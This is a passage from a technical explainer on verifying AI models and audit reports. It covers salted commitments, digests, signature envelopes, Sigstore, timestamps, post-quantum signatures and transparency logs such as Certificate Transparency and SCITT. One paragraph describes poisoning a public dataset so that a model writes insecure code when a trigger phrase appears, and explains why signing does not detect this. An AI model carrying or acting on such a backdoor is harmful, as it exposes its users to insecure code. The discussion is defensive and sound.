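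A bare digest would reveal the score. There are only 1,001 possible results, from 0 to 1,000 refusals, so a laptop can hash them all in a fraction of a second and find the match. For a yes-or-no answer, two guesses are enough. Preimage resistance doesn't prevent this, because it concerns randomly chosen digests, not inputs that somebody can list.

The remedy is a *salt*, a long random value that the evaluator generates and keeps secret. It publishes

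c = SHA-256(salt ‖ score)

where ‖ means that one value follows directly after the other. With a random salt of 32 bytes, an outsider would have to guess both the salt and the score, and there are 2²⁵⁶ possible salts. To reveal the result, the evaluator publishes the salt and the score, and anyone can recompute *c*. This is a *salted commitment*. The evaluator can't later claim a different score, because it would need another salt and score that hash to the same *c*, which is a collision.

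The salt must have a fixed length. Otherwise, the evaluator could commit to a salt followed by "970" and later claim that the salt ended in 9 and the score was 70. The bytes would be identical, so the check would pass. The evaluator also needs a fresh salt for each value. If it used one salt for ten yes-or-no answers, revealing the first answer would let everyone work out the other nine.

The same precaution applies to confidential documents. An auditor can safely publish the digest of a secret report if nobody could guess the text. But if the report is a standard form with a few boxes to tick, a competitor could fill it out in every possible way and hash each version to find the one that matches. Fisa's program is open to a similar attack because, when it measures a model's speed, it records the prompt's digest and length instead of the prompt. Anyone with a list of likely prompts could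 test them against that record. A salt would prevent this as long as it stayed secret.

### Copies, behaviour and the source of the digest

Many buyers will not run the developer's original files. The bank might *quantise* the model by storing each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights shrink from 140 GB to 35 GB. The bank might also *fine-tune* the model by training it a little further on its own documents. Either copy may behave much like the original, but it will have a completely different digest. Even saving the same numbers in another file format changes the digest.

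Digests can't show how close a copy is to its original. A model with one altered parameter and an unrelated model both have digests that look nothing like the original's. The evaluator's statement about 970 refusals therefore doesn't cover the quantised copy, and the bank can't tell from the digests whether the copy would refuse 965 requests or 500. CoSAI says whoever makes a derived model must sign it separately, and recommends linking signatures so a buyer can trace a copy back to its source.

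How well the bank can check such a link depends on what was done to the model. Some quantisation programs always give the same output for the same input, so if the developer names the program, version and settings, the bank can repeat the conversion and compare digests. Fine-tuning is expensive to repeat, and a second run may not produce exactly the same weights. If the fine-tuner changed only some layers, Sentry's option to record one digest per layer would at least show which layers stayed the same. But a short fine-tuning run could remove most of a model's refusals without making the record of the copy's origin inaccurate, so the bank needs somebody to test the copy to check a claim about its behaviour.

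The original's digest doesn't show how the model behaves either. If the model already had a backdoor when the evaluator tested it, all the digests will match. The same weights can also behave differently with other instructions or surrounding software. Caleta can identify more of the system by recording the digest of the program that runs the model, along with its settings. None of this helps a customer who rents the model over the internet and has no files to hash.

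A digest stored on the same server as the model has the same weakness as a signing key stored there, because an intruder can replace it along with the files. Comparing digests will then catch a damaged download but not a deliberate swap. Gan and Ghodsi note that model pages on Hugging Face may include checksums supplied by the provider, but that users have no certain way to verify them. The bank could check one model by phoning the developer and comparing the 64 characters aloud, if it was sure who had answered, but a bank that loads hundreds of models needs software to establish who vouches for each digest.

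## Digital signatures: identifying who made a statement

If the developer signs its manifest, the bank's software can check that the digests in it came from the developer. The developer first generates a key pair. It publishes the public key and keeps the other half, the *private key*, secret. Signing and verification are two functions:

signature = Sign(private key, message)

Verify(public key, message, signature) = valid or invalid

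A 64-byte signature can cover a message of any length, because the signing program hashes the message first. If anyone changes a single bit of the message, verification fails. In a secure scheme, nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature on a new message, even after collecting signatures on a million others they chose.

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't show who that person was, when they signed, or whether the message is true.

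### A correctly signed, poisoned model

Suppose somebody plants examples in a public dataset to teach models to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. The developer trains on the dataset without noticing them and signs the four files. The bank's check still passes because the files are the ones the developer released.

*AI Supply Chain Security* (Campbell, 2026, preprint) lists this kind of poisoning among the attacks that compromise a model before deployment. It also notes that people can't easily inspect weights for tampering, and presents signatures as a way to detect it. But a signature reveals only changes made after signing.

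The same thing happened with ordinary software in the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020. Intruders altered the company's build process, and SolarWinds then signed the infected update itself. CoSAI cites the attack as a case of a leaked signing key, but it is a better example of this problem.

Once somebody finds the backdoor, the signature still shows that the developer released the poisoned files, so the bank needn't suspect the host. CoSAI recommends signing a model at the end of training and again at publication, which would let the developer compare the two sets of digests to see whether anyone changed the weights in between. If the poison came from the training data, the two sets will match.

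### What exactly the issuer signs

Suppose the evaluator's result is these 31 bytes (a real statement would also include the model's digests):

`{"refused":970,"requests":1000}`

Suppose the evaluator also signs test plans with the same key, and in a plan the same two fields mean "to pass, a model must refuse 970 of 1,000 requests". If the evaluator signs only the 31 bytes, a dishonest developer can present a signed plan as a result. The signature will be valid even if nobody ran the test.

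The Dead Simple Signing Envelope (DSSE) prevents this by including the type of statement in the signed bytes. As Sigstore's *package dsse* defines them, these are the text "DSSEv1", the length of the type, the type, the length of the body and the body, with spaces in between. With two invented types, the result and the plan become:

`DSSEv1 11 eval/result 31 {"refused":970,"requests":1000}`

`DSSEv1 9 eval/plan 31 {"refused":970,"requests":1000}`

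The bytes differ, so the plan's signature does not verify for the result. The lengths prevent anyone from moving the boundary between two fields, just as a fixed-length salt does in a commitment.

The envelope contains the body, the type and a list of signatures. Each signature can come with a key identifier that the bank's software uses to choose a public key to try. The signature doesn't cover the identifier, so anyone can change it, and the software must not treat it as proof of who signed.

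DSSE signs the body as raw bytes. JSON, the text format in the example, can hold the same data with its fields in a different order or with extra spaces, so some older schemes convert the body to a canonical encoding before signing it. The DSSE project avoids this step because it gives attackers another piece of software to exploit.

Schaad, in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE)*, defines *COSE_Sign1*, which does a similar job in CBOR, a compact binary format. It has four parts, which are the protected headers, the unprotected headers, the body and the signature. The issuer signs an encoding of this list:

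["Signature1", protected headers, external data, body]

For the evaluator's result, the protected headers would contain the signature algorithm and the type eval/result, and the unprotected headers could contain the key identifier. COSE makes the type optional and lets the issuer put it in either set of headers. If the evaluator puts the type in the unprotected headers, the dishonest developer can change eval/plan to eval/result without invalidating the signature. DSSE prevents this because its signature always covers the type.

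COSE has features that DSSE lacks, including signatures that can cover external data. This is data that both sides already know and don't need to send, such as a request number that the bank gave the evaluator. If somebody copies a statement that the evaluator made for another customer, it will fail the bank's check because the request number is different.

*JWS* (JSON Web Signature) is one of two older formats that are also common. Many websites use it for login tokens. It converts a header and a body to plain text characters, then signs them. The DSSE project rejected JWS for having "too many insecure implementations and features". In the best-known failure, some libraries used whatever algorithm the header specified and accepted messages whose header specified "none".

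*PKCS#7* and its successor CMS can hold certificates, several signatures and timestamps in one binary file. Microsoft uses the format to sign Windows programs. In a January 2026 mailing-list discussion, one participant asked whether a signature format needs to support timestamps, and another warned that added features eventually turn every such format into a copy of CMS. Obenour (2026) replied that metadata generally belongs in the content being signed. That works for the date of a test, but not for a timestamp showing when a signature existed, which can only be made after the issuer has signed.

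| Envelope | Encoding | Does the signature cover the type? |
|---|---|---|
| DSSE | Usually JSON | Always |
| COSE_Sign1 | CBOR | If the issuer puts it in the protected headers |
| JWS | JSON converted to plain characters | If the issuer puts it in the protected header |
| PKCS#7 / CMS | Older binary format | If the issuer uses signed attributes |

CoSAI prefers DSSE for models because it is simple and easy to implement. It also wants the signature in a separate file, since storing signatures inside models would mean adapting a growing number of model formats. CoSAI describes COSE as complex to implement and manage, especially at scale or in systems that don't use CBOR, and says that PKCS#7 produces large signatures and slows processing. However, it considers COSE or PKCS#7 more suitable for "more complex workflows that require robust security and interoperability".

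All three formats can use the same signature algorithms and differ mainly in the features around the signature, although that wording could suggest that DSSE is less secure. COSE can also keep its signature separate from the body, and a few extra kilobytes hardly matter next to a 140 GB model. Simplicity is CoSAI's best reason, because each optional feature gives programmers another chance to make a mistake.

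Programmers can make mistakes with simple formats too. OSV's *GHSA-jfc7-64v2-mr8c* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a Sigstore library that dropped part of each unusual character in the type before checking the signature. An attacker could replace ordinary letters with characters that were shortened to the same bytes, and the signature would still pass. The attacker couldn't turn eval/plan into eval/result this way, because their letters have different bytes, but could produce a garbled type that other software might mishandle. Version 3.2.1 fixed the flaw.

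In one common arrangement, plans and results share the same envelope type, and a second type inside the body identifies the kind of claim. JFrog's *Evidence Envelope*, documentation from a software distribution company, gives "application/vnd.in-toto+json" as the envelope type for all of the company's evidence. The signature covers the inner type, but the bank's software must also check that it is the expected one. According to OSV's *GHSA-w6c6-c85g-mmv6* (2026), a command in Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, could report "Verified OK" when the inner type was wrong.

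### Linking a key to a name

A public key is a string of bytes with no name in it. The evaluator can give the bank its public key, perhaps in their contract, and the bank can add it to a list. The bank then has to trust whoever delivered the key, and trust the evaluator to protect the private key for as long as it is in use. This works well for three issuers, but with 300 the bank has to collect every key and find out whenever one changes.

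A *certificate authority* (CA) can take over most of this work by signing a *certificate*, a statement that a public key belongs to a named party between two dates. If the bank has the CA's public key, it can check the certificates of issuers it has never dealt with. The bank must trust the CA to confirm identities and protect its own key. Banks usually accept several CAs, and any of them could issue a certificate in the evaluator's name, so the bank's security depends on the least careful one.

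Both approaches leave the issuer with a private key to protect for months or years. Sigstore avoids this by creating a new key for each signature and linking it to an account that the issuer already has. Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* describes how its certificate authority, Fulcio, issues the certificates. The whole process goes as follows:

1. The signing program creates a key pair in memory.
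2. One of the evaluator's staff logs in through Google, Microsoft or GitHub. The provider returns a signed token that names the account. (Automated processes can get tokens too.)
3. The program sends Fulcio the token and the public key. It also signs the account's identifier with the private key and sends that signature.
4. Fulcio checks the token against the provider's published keys, and checks the signature against the public key it received.
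5. Fulcio issues a certificate that links the public key to the account, and records the certificate in a public log.
6. The program signs the statement and discards the private key. The signature and certificate go into a second public log, which adds the time.

The signature in step 3 shows that the applicant holds the private key. Without this signature, a rival could get a certificate linking its own account to the evaluator's public key, then claim the evaluator's signatures as its own.

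According to Sigstore's *A Free-to-Use CA For Code Signing*, the certificates are valid for 10 minutes. The bank can still check the statement years later, because the second log shows that the evaluator signed it within those 10 minutes.

Anyone with a Google account can get a valid certificate this way, so the bank must specify whose signature it expects. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of its model-signing software, require both the expected identity and the login provider. The bank still has to learn from a reliable source which account the evaluator uses, but that account name can stay the same for years while the keys change with every signature.

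| Method | Whom the bank trusts, besides the issuer |
|---|---|
| Bare key | Whoever delivered the key |
| Certificate authority | Every CA on the bank's list |
| Sigstore | The login provider, Fulcio, the operators of the logs and the people who watch the logs |

Sigstore users also trust the keyholders who sign its *trust root*, the list of keys for checking its certificates and logs. Sigstore's *Security model* describes five keyholders from different companies and academic institutions.

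A thief who takes over the evaluator's login account can obtain genuine certificates in its name. Sigstore's main safeguard is that certificates are useless unless they appear in the public log, where the evaluator can spot them. But Fulcio doesn't monitor the log for its users, and Sigstore acknowledges that misbehaviour might go undetected if nobody does. The announcement's claim that a rogue insider "cannot" release models in the company's name is therefore too strong. The log helps the company discover such a release, but perhaps after the bank has installed the model.

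Sigstore's *Threat Model* recommends two-factor login for every account that signs. PyPI's *security model*, which covers a large public collection of Python software, warns that signing does not replace basic measures such as limiting who can start the publishing process. Such limits matter when a developer automates model signing, because any employee who can start the process can get a model signed.

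The bank also relies on its verification software, and several Sigstore libraries had serious faults in 2026. OSV's *GHSA-mhg6-2q2v-9h2c* (2026) reports that the Ruby version accepted a file even when its digest didn't match the signed statement. A JavaScript version let users require particular certificate fields but never checked them, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48815* (2026). Neither fault would show up when the bank checked a genuine model. The bank could catch such faults by regularly testing that the software rejects an altered file and a signature from the wrong account.

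### Stolen keys and backdated audits

Suppose an auditor has an ordinary certificate that covers all of 2027, and a thief copies the auditor's private key in June. The thief writes a report saying the developer passed an audit in March, dates it March and signs it. The signature is valid, and the date falls within the certificate's term.

In August, the auditor discovers the theft and asks its CA to *revoke* the certificate, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. The CA adds the certificate to a public list that the bank's software checks. But the auditor also signed a genuine report in February. If the bank rejects everything signed with the key, it loses that report, but if it accepts reports dated before June, it also accepts the forgery.

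A *trusted timestamp* solves this problem. When the auditor signs the February report, it sends a digest of the signature to a *timestamp authority*. The authority adds the current time, signs the digest and time together, and returns the result. This shows that the signature existed by that time. The thief can't get a timestamp earlier than June unless the timestamp authority cheats or loses control of its own key. The bank can therefore accept signatures with timestamps from before the theft and reject the rest.

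To apply this rule, the bank needs to know when the key was stolen, but the auditor may know only when it noticed the theft. A cautious bank would use the last date on which the auditor can show that nobody else had the key. The bank might then reject some genuine reports, but the auditor could sign those again with a new key.

Timestamps also make it harder for the auditor to disown its work. If the developer suffers a breach, the auditor might claim that the thief wrote the favourable February report. A February timestamp shows that the signature existed four months before the theft. RFC 9921, the internet standard for adding such timestamps to COSE signatures, lists preventing this kind of denial as one use, but its main purpose is to keep signatures checkable after the certificate expires.

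The standard has the issuer sign first and then timestamp the signature, to record when the issuer signed. It also allows an issuer to timestamp the document before signing it, but that timestamp shows only that the text existed at the time. Suppose an auditor timestamped a favourable draft in March and then abandoned it. A thief who had the auditor's signing key and found the draft in June could sign it, and the March timestamp would make the forgery look genuine.

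With Sigstore, the thief would have little chance to steal a private key, because the key exists only in memory and its certificate lasts 10 minutes. Sigstore therefore doesn't need revocation lists. The thief could still take over the auditor's login account in June and sign a backdated audit, but the certificate and log entry would carry June dates. The bank would spot the backdating if its software compared the date in the report with the one in the log.

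However, Sigstore cannot revoke what the thief has already signed. The auditor would have to recover its account and tell the bank which log entries to ignore. According to Sigstore, the log's operator could also fake the time of an entry, more easily over short periods than over long ones. Users can add a timestamp from a separate authority, so a false time would require both operators to cheat or make the same mistake.

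### Preparing for quantum computers

Most signing systems today use RSA, ECDSA or Ed25519. With any of these, someone with a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key and then sign anything in the issuer's name. No known machine is large enough, but signatures may have to stay secure for many years.

The danger is to people who first check a signature, or have to check it again, after a quantum computer capable of forging it exists. Campbell calls this "harvest now, forge later", by analogy with spies who collect encrypted messages today to read when quantum computers arrive. The analogy is loose because a forger needs only the public key, which issuers publish anyway, and because a quantum computer in 2040 can't undo a check that the bank made in 2027.

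In August 2024, NIST published standards for two kinds of signature designed to resist quantum computers. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, whose security cryptographers have studied for longer. Both produce far larger signatures than Ed25519.

| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
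|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s (smaller signatures) | 32 | 7,856 |
| SLH-DSA-128f (faster signing) | 32 | 17,088 |

These sizes are negligible for one signature on a 140 GB model, but they add up in a large archive of signed statements. A signed statement often comes with two certificates, each containing a key and a signature. Together, the three signatures and two keys take up 256 bytes with Ed25519 and 13,831 bytes with ML-DSA-65. For ten million such statements, they take up 2.6 GB with Ed25519 and 138 GB with ML-DSA-65.

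NIST's draft transition plan of November 2024 would discourage the weaker permitted versions of RSA and ECDSA after 2030, and disallow RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519 after 2035. The US National Security Agency requires national security systems to use only quantum-resistant algorithms for signing software by 2030. These dates bind US agencies and their suppliers, not our bank. But the EU's AI Act has a ten-year rule, so a declaration of conformity signed in 2028 will have to last until 2038.

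The envelopes need little change, because DSSE works with any signature algorithm and COSE names algorithms from a list that its maintainers can extend. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, has supported ML-DSA and SLH-DSA since April 2025. Sigstore's data formats include identifiers for ML-DSA, which its developers introduced as experimental. But the evaluator gains little by switching if its CA still signs certificates with ECDSA, because a forger with a quantum computer can work out the CA's private key and issue a false certificate in the evaluator's name.

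During the transition, issuers can use *hybrid signatures*, signing the same statement with both an old and a new algorithm. If the bank requires both signatures to be valid, a forger has to break both algorithms. This also protects the bank if somebody finds a flaw in ML-DSA, which is much newer than RSA. Campbell adds that hybrids keep working with older verification software, but this is true only if that software ignores the new signature, which leaves its users unprotected against quantum computers.

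Switching algorithms protects only statements signed after the switch. Suppose a court in 2045 wants to know whether the auditor signed its report in 2027. By then, anyone with a quantum computer might be able to forge both the auditor's Ed25519 signature and an ECDSA-signed timestamp dated 2027.

To prevent this, somebody has to renew the evidence while the old algorithms are still secure. In 2034, for example, an archive could send a digest of the report, the signature and the old timestamp to a timestamp authority that uses ML-DSA. The court would first check the new timestamp, which would show that the old evidence existed in 2034, before anyone could forge it. The court could then still rely on the old timestamp and signature. A renewal after somebody had broken the old algorithms would not prove that the evidence was genuine, because the archive might be renewing a forgery.

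The auditor could instead sign the report again with a new algorithm, but only if it still exists and is willing. Anyone who kept the files can get a new timestamp without the auditor's help. They should also keep the certificates and revocation lists from 2027, since the court will need them to confirm that the key belonged to the auditor and that nobody had reported it stolen.

Hash functions can become outdated too. If SHA-256 begins to weaken, the archive will have to hash the original files again with a stronger function before requesting a new timestamp. It therefore has to keep all 140 GB of the developer's model weights, because it can't compute the new hashes from the old digests.

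## Transparency logs: making signed statements public and hard to withdraw

Signing reports doesn't prevent an auditor from issuing two that contradict each other. The auditor could tell the bank that the developer meets every requirement and send a regulator a second report that lists three failures. Both signatures would be valid, and neither reader would know about the other report. If the developer later suffered a breach, the auditor could also stop circulating the favourable report and hope that nobody had kept a copy.

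A *transparency log* makes both tricks harder. It is a public or shared record whose operator can add entries but can't remove them without readers being able to notice. If the bank and the regulator accept only reports that appear in the log, each can see what the auditor told the other, and the favourable report stays in the log after the breach.

### Why browsers demand logged certificates

Transparency logs became common because of false web certificates. Browsers trust many certificate authorities (CAs), and almost any of them can issue a certificate for any website. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Somebody used that one to intercept the traffic of Gmail users in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not warn the public. The Google certificate came to light in late August,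 after a user in Iran reported a warning in Chrome. Google had no list of certificates issued in its name to check.

Certificate Transparency (CT) supplies that list. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes a system in which CAs submit their certificates to public logs, and website owners watch the logs for certificates they didn't request. An owner who finds a false certificate can get it revoked and, in a bad case, persuade browser makers to stop trusting the CA, but CT doesn't prevent the CA from issuing the certificate in the first place.

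CAs had little reason to publicise their own mistakes, so browser makers forced them to. According to DigiCert, a large CA, Google required CAs to log Extended Validation certificates (the kind with the strictest identity checks) from 2015, and all other web certificates from April 2018. Chrome rejects certificates without signed timestamps from approved logs, so if a CA skips the logs, Chrome users can't open its customers' websites normally. The bank could likewise refuse attestations that come without proof of logging.

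### A tree of eight statements

Suppose a log contains eight statements, numbered 0 to 7, and the auditor's is the last. The operator hashes each statement to get eight *leaf hashes*, here called a to h. It hashes these in pairs, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value, the *root*, remains. This structure is a *Merkle tree*.

```
                  root
              /          \
         abcd              efgh
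        /    \            /    \
      ab      cd        ef      gh
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    a    b  c    d    e    f  g    h
    0    1  2    3    4    5  6    7
```

The operator signs the root. To prove that the auditor's statement is in the tree, it gives the bank three hashes: g, ef and abcd. The bank already has the statement, so it can compute the rest:

1. h = H(0 ‖ statement 7)
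2. gh = H(1 ‖ g ‖ h)
3. efgh = H(1 ‖ ef ‖ gh)
4. root = H(1 ‖ abcd ‖ efgh)

If the result is the root that the operator signed, the statement is in the tree. This is called an *inclusion proof*. To forge one, the operator would have to find a collision in the hash function. The software uses the statement's number to determine on which side to put each hash. In binary, 7 is 111, and each 1 means the hash from the proof goes on the left. Birkholz and colleagues give a sample proof of the same shape, with tree size 8, leaf index 7 and three hashes.

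The 0 and 1 in the formulas are single bytes that mark leaves and inner nodes. Without them, somebody could present the 64 bytes g ‖ h as a statement. Their hash would be gh, so the proof would succeed even though nobody had registered that statement.

Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to a proof. With about a million entries (2²⁰), a proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, and with a billion it needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Some proofs are shorter because the tree doesn't have to be balanced. For example, if a ninth statement arrives, the operator pairs it directly with the root of the first eight, so its proof is a single hash.

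### Checking that the log only grows

An inclusion proof applies to one version of the log. To check that the operator hasn't changed older entries, the bank needs a *consistency proof* between two versions.

Suppose the bank saved the root H(1 ‖ abcd ‖ ef) when the log had six statements. Now the log has eight, and the operator supplies abcd, ef and gh. The bank combines abcd and ef and checks that the result matches the root it saved. It then computes efgh from ef and gh, combines abcd with efgh, and checks that the result matches the new root. If both match, the first six statements are the same in both versions, because both calculations use the same abcd and ef. If the operator had since altered statement 3, abcd would be different and no set of hashes could produce both roots. For a log with a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes.

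### Two versions of one log

The operator can still keep two logs, one with the favourable report as statement 7 and the other with the report of three failures in its place. The operator shows the first log to the bank and the second to the regulator, and keeps adding entries to both. Each reader gets valid inclusion and consistency proofs for its own version. This is called *equivocation*, or forking the log.

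Birkholz and colleagues write that any auditor with read access can easily pinpoint an inconsistency, which is true if the log has been rewritten but not if it has been forked and the auditor sees only one branch. Laurie and colleagues are more cautious, saying that because of this forking attack, users must treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the remedy to other work.

Readers can detect this by comparing roots. If the bank and the regulator each hold a signed root for eight entries and the two roots differ, they have proof that the operator cheated. But a bank can't contact every other reader whenever it checks a report, so independent parties called *witnesses* do the comparing. A witness stores the last root it saw, requires a consistency proof for each new one, and adds its own signature if the proof succeeds. It doesn't have to read the entries, so it can be a small,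 cheap machine.

The number of signatures the bank requires determines how many dishonest witnesses the operator needs to fork the log. Suppose there are five witnesses and the bank requires three signatures. To fork the log, the operator needs three signatures on each branch, or six in total, so at least one witness must sign both, which an honest witness won't do. If the bank required only two, the operator could show one branch to two honest witnesses and the other branch to two more. If it required four, the operator would need three dishonest witnesses, but the log would also stop whenever two witnesses were offline.

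*Monitors* read the entries. A website owner has a good reason to look for false certificates in its name, and an auditor has the same reason to look for reports signed with its stolen key. It is less clear who would look for contradictory reports from the same auditor. Buyers and regulators would benefit most, but each might leave the job to the others.

Using several logs makes that job bigger. If the bank relies on one log and the regulator on another, the auditor can register a different report in each without any operator misbehaving. CT monitors deal with this by watching all the approved logs. Chrome's team also checks the operators. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a system that tests each log's availability, the presence of certificates and the consistency of its tree. The team aims to respond to problems within 24 hours. Even so, Hardenize, a company that monitors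 website security, notes that several operators could collude to hide a certificate that browsers would accept. It suggests checking the logs for certificates that people encounter on the web.

### Cheaper logs, and certificates made from logs

Running a log for the whole web has turned out to be expensive. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Its logs used the original 2013 design and kept their entries in databases of 7 to 10 terabytes each, at a cost of nearly a million dollars a year. Few organisations could afford that, which is a problem for a system that depends on independent operators.

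The original design also let logs add certificates after a delay. When a CA submitted a certificate, the log immediately returned a signed timestamp, which served as a promise to add the certificate later, usually within 24 hours. Aas reports that important logs failed to do this several times. Browsers can stop trusting such a log, which disrupts everyone who uses it.

A newer design, proposed by Filippo Valsorda in 2023, stores the tree as fixed files called *tiles*, each with 256 hashes or certificates. Readers download the tiles they need and work out the proofs themselves, so the operator needs only ordinary file storage. The log also adds each certificate before it returns the timestamp, which makes submissions slightly slower but removes the promise to add the certificate later. Let's Encrypt has moved to this design, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page. In *Discussion*,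 a November 2025 mailing-list post for Chrome's CT team, DeBlasio proposed to stop requiring a timestamp from at least one old-style log.

Chrome's notice, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, warned that monitors might start to miss certificates after the switch if their software couldn't read the new logs. A new log format can therefore weaken the log's protection even when every operator is honest.

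The next step may be to build certificates out of log entries. Signatures that resist quantum computers are large, and Google (2026) has no immediate plan for Chrome to accept them in traditional web certificates. Google is working with others on *Merkle Tree Certificates*, which replace the usual chain of signatures with a compact proof. Under the draft design, each CA keeps a log of everything it issues. A certificate consists of an inclusion proof, the CA's signature on a view of the log, and signatures from other parties who check that the log works properly. An inclusion proof for a log of a million entries takes 640 bytes, less than a fifth of the size of one ML-DSA-65 signature. A CA couldn't issue a valid certificate without logging it, because the certificate includes the proof of logging.

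### Registering the auditor's report

In 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, extended logging from certificates to statements about any product. Its architecture, Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT), became RFC 9943 in June. A companion standard, *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (RFC 9942) by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines the format of the log's proofs.

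The auditor first makes a *signed statement*. In SCITT, this is a COSE_Sign1 message whose protected headers name the issuer and a subject. The subject is a label the issuer chooses, such as developer.example/model-1. If the evaluator uses the same label, the bank can collect both parties' statements about the model. But the evaluator may use a different label, and a label can't identify exact files as a digest can, so the auditor should also list the relevant digests in the statement.

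The auditor sends the statement to the log. The operator checks the signature and the required headers, then applies its *registration policy*, its rules for what the log accepts. A log for AI audits might admit only auditors whose keys it has checked against California's registry. The operator must record the policy in the log, along with the list of authorities it trusts to identify issuers, and must keep enough information for outsiders to repeat its checks. If the operator admitted an unregistered auditor, readers could show that it had broken its own rules. But RFC 9943 allows a policy that accepts every authenticated statement, so the bank should read the policy before it treats registration in the log as a sign of quality.

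Once the statement is in the tree, the operator returns a *receipt*, which contains the inclusion proof and the operator's signature on the root. RFC 9943 forbids operators to release a receipt any earlier, so it can't be just a promise to add the statement later, as the old CT timestamps were. The receipt normally omits the root, so the bank's software has to compute it from the auditor's statement and the three hashes before checking the signature. Steele and colleagues recommend omitting the root because software might otherwise accept a genuine signature on a root unrelated to the statement.

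The auditor then turns its statement into a *transparent statement* by adding the receipt to the unprotected headers. The auditor's signature doesn't cover those headers, so it stays valid. The headers can hold receipts from several logs, and a bank that requires two can be deceived only if both operators cheat or lose control of their keys. The bank can check the signature and receipts offline with the auditor's key and the operators' keys.

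The standard permits the bank to check only the receipt and skip the auditor's signature, on the grounds that the operator has already verified the signature. A careful bank would check both, because skipping the signature saves almost no work and makes the bank depend on the operator's honesty about who signed.

### Rekor

Rekor, the public log where Sigstore's tools record each signature, has done a similar job for software for several years. Rekor verifies the signature and adds an entry to a Merkle tree. The tools save the proof in the same bundle as the signature, so the bank can check it offline. The current version, released in 2025, uses tiles, as the newer CT logs do. It no longer supplies the time of signing, so the tools get a timestamp from a separate authority.

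| | Certificate Transparency | Rekor | SCITT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes into the log | Web certificates | Digests, signatures, and certificates or keys | Signed statements, with the content in full or as a digest |
| Who can add entries | Anyone with a certificate from an accepted CA | Anyone | Whoever satisfies the registration policy |
| What the submitter gets back | A signed timestamp | An inclusion proof and a signed root | A receipt with an inclusion proof |

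Rekor is convenient for an evaluator that already uses Sigstore. Anyone can start using it today, so an entry is not evidence that the signer is a competent evaluator. A monitor can use Rekor to find everything signed from the evaluator's account but has to get the statements themselves elsewhere. SCITT's registration policies could give buyers more assurance, if somebody runs a log with a demanding policy and enforces it.

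### What SCITT still lacks

*Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) defines a web interface through which software communicates with a log, which RFC 9943 doesn't specify. The auditor's software submits a statement and gets either a receipt or an address where it can collect one later. Other requests fetch the log's public keys or a fresh receipt for an old entry. Fresh receipts will be useful if quantum computers threaten the log's signature algorithm, because the operator can sign the same entry's proof again with a new key.

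The auditor can't delete a report that turns out to be wrong. It should instead register a new statement with the same issuer and subject. The old receipt remains valid, so a bank that checks the old report offline won't learn of the correction. The interface has no request that lists all statements about a subject, and RFC 9942's Merkle tree supports proofs of inclusion and consistency but not of absence. To be sure that no correction exists, the bank has to read the log or rely on a search service that does.

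The interface was close to publication in late November 2026, when the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed it in the queue for final editing. The page also listed two further receipt formats at earlier stages. The IETF's steering group was due to decide on one of them on 17 December, and the working group had posted the first version of the other on 21 November. Another 39 related documents appeared on the page, and many were individual proposals about AI agents. Anyone can submit an individual proposal.

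The format due for a decision is for logs built with Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF). These logs run inside trusted execution environments, parts of a processor that isolate a program from the machine's owner. The hardware is meant to stop the operator from signing false receipts, but the operator can restart the service after a failure. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) warn in *CCF Profile for COSE Receipts* that a dishonest operator could restart from an old copy of the log and drop the latest entries. If the bank has kept its receipt for the auditor's report, it can check whether the report is still in the restarted log. An attacker who broke the hardware's protection could also fork the log.

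The June version of this profile defines inclusion proofs but no consistency proofs. RFC 9943 allows this because it requires logs to support only inclusion proofs. Without consistency proofs, the bank can't check with a few hundred bytes that nobody rewrote the log's history, so somebody has to replay the entries. Steele and colleagues also caution developers not to expect software for one kind of log to work with another. SCITT gives every log a common envelope, but the proofs inside it can differ.

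### Keeping the report secret

If the auditor doesn't want to send its full report to a log operator, it can make the report's digest the content of the statement. COSE also lets an issuer detach the content from the signature, but this doesn't keep the report from the operator, who still needs the content to check the signature. In an example from Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud that uses a digest, the headers also include the hash function and the original file's type and location.

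The operator then verifies the auditor's signature on the digest without seeing the report. The auditor gives the report to the bank, which hashes it and compares the result with the logged digest. If the auditor gave the regulator a different report, its digest would differ. For a short or standardised report, the auditor should log a salted commitment instead of a bare digest.

The operator can no longer judge the content, though. It can set a registration policy that requires an issuer, a subject and a digest, but it can't require the report to list the auditor's exceptions, or even confirm that the digest belongs to a report.

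A digest also leaves the headers visible. If the log is public, a competitor can see that the auditor registered five statements about the developer's unreleased model in one week, and might guess that a launch is near. Birkholz and colleagues warn that people could combine a log with data from other services to work out the order in which artifacts were built, signed and uploaded. Receipts also include the size of the log, which can reveal information. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that contains only breach notices, where each new notice reveals how many came before it.

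### False reports and misleading order

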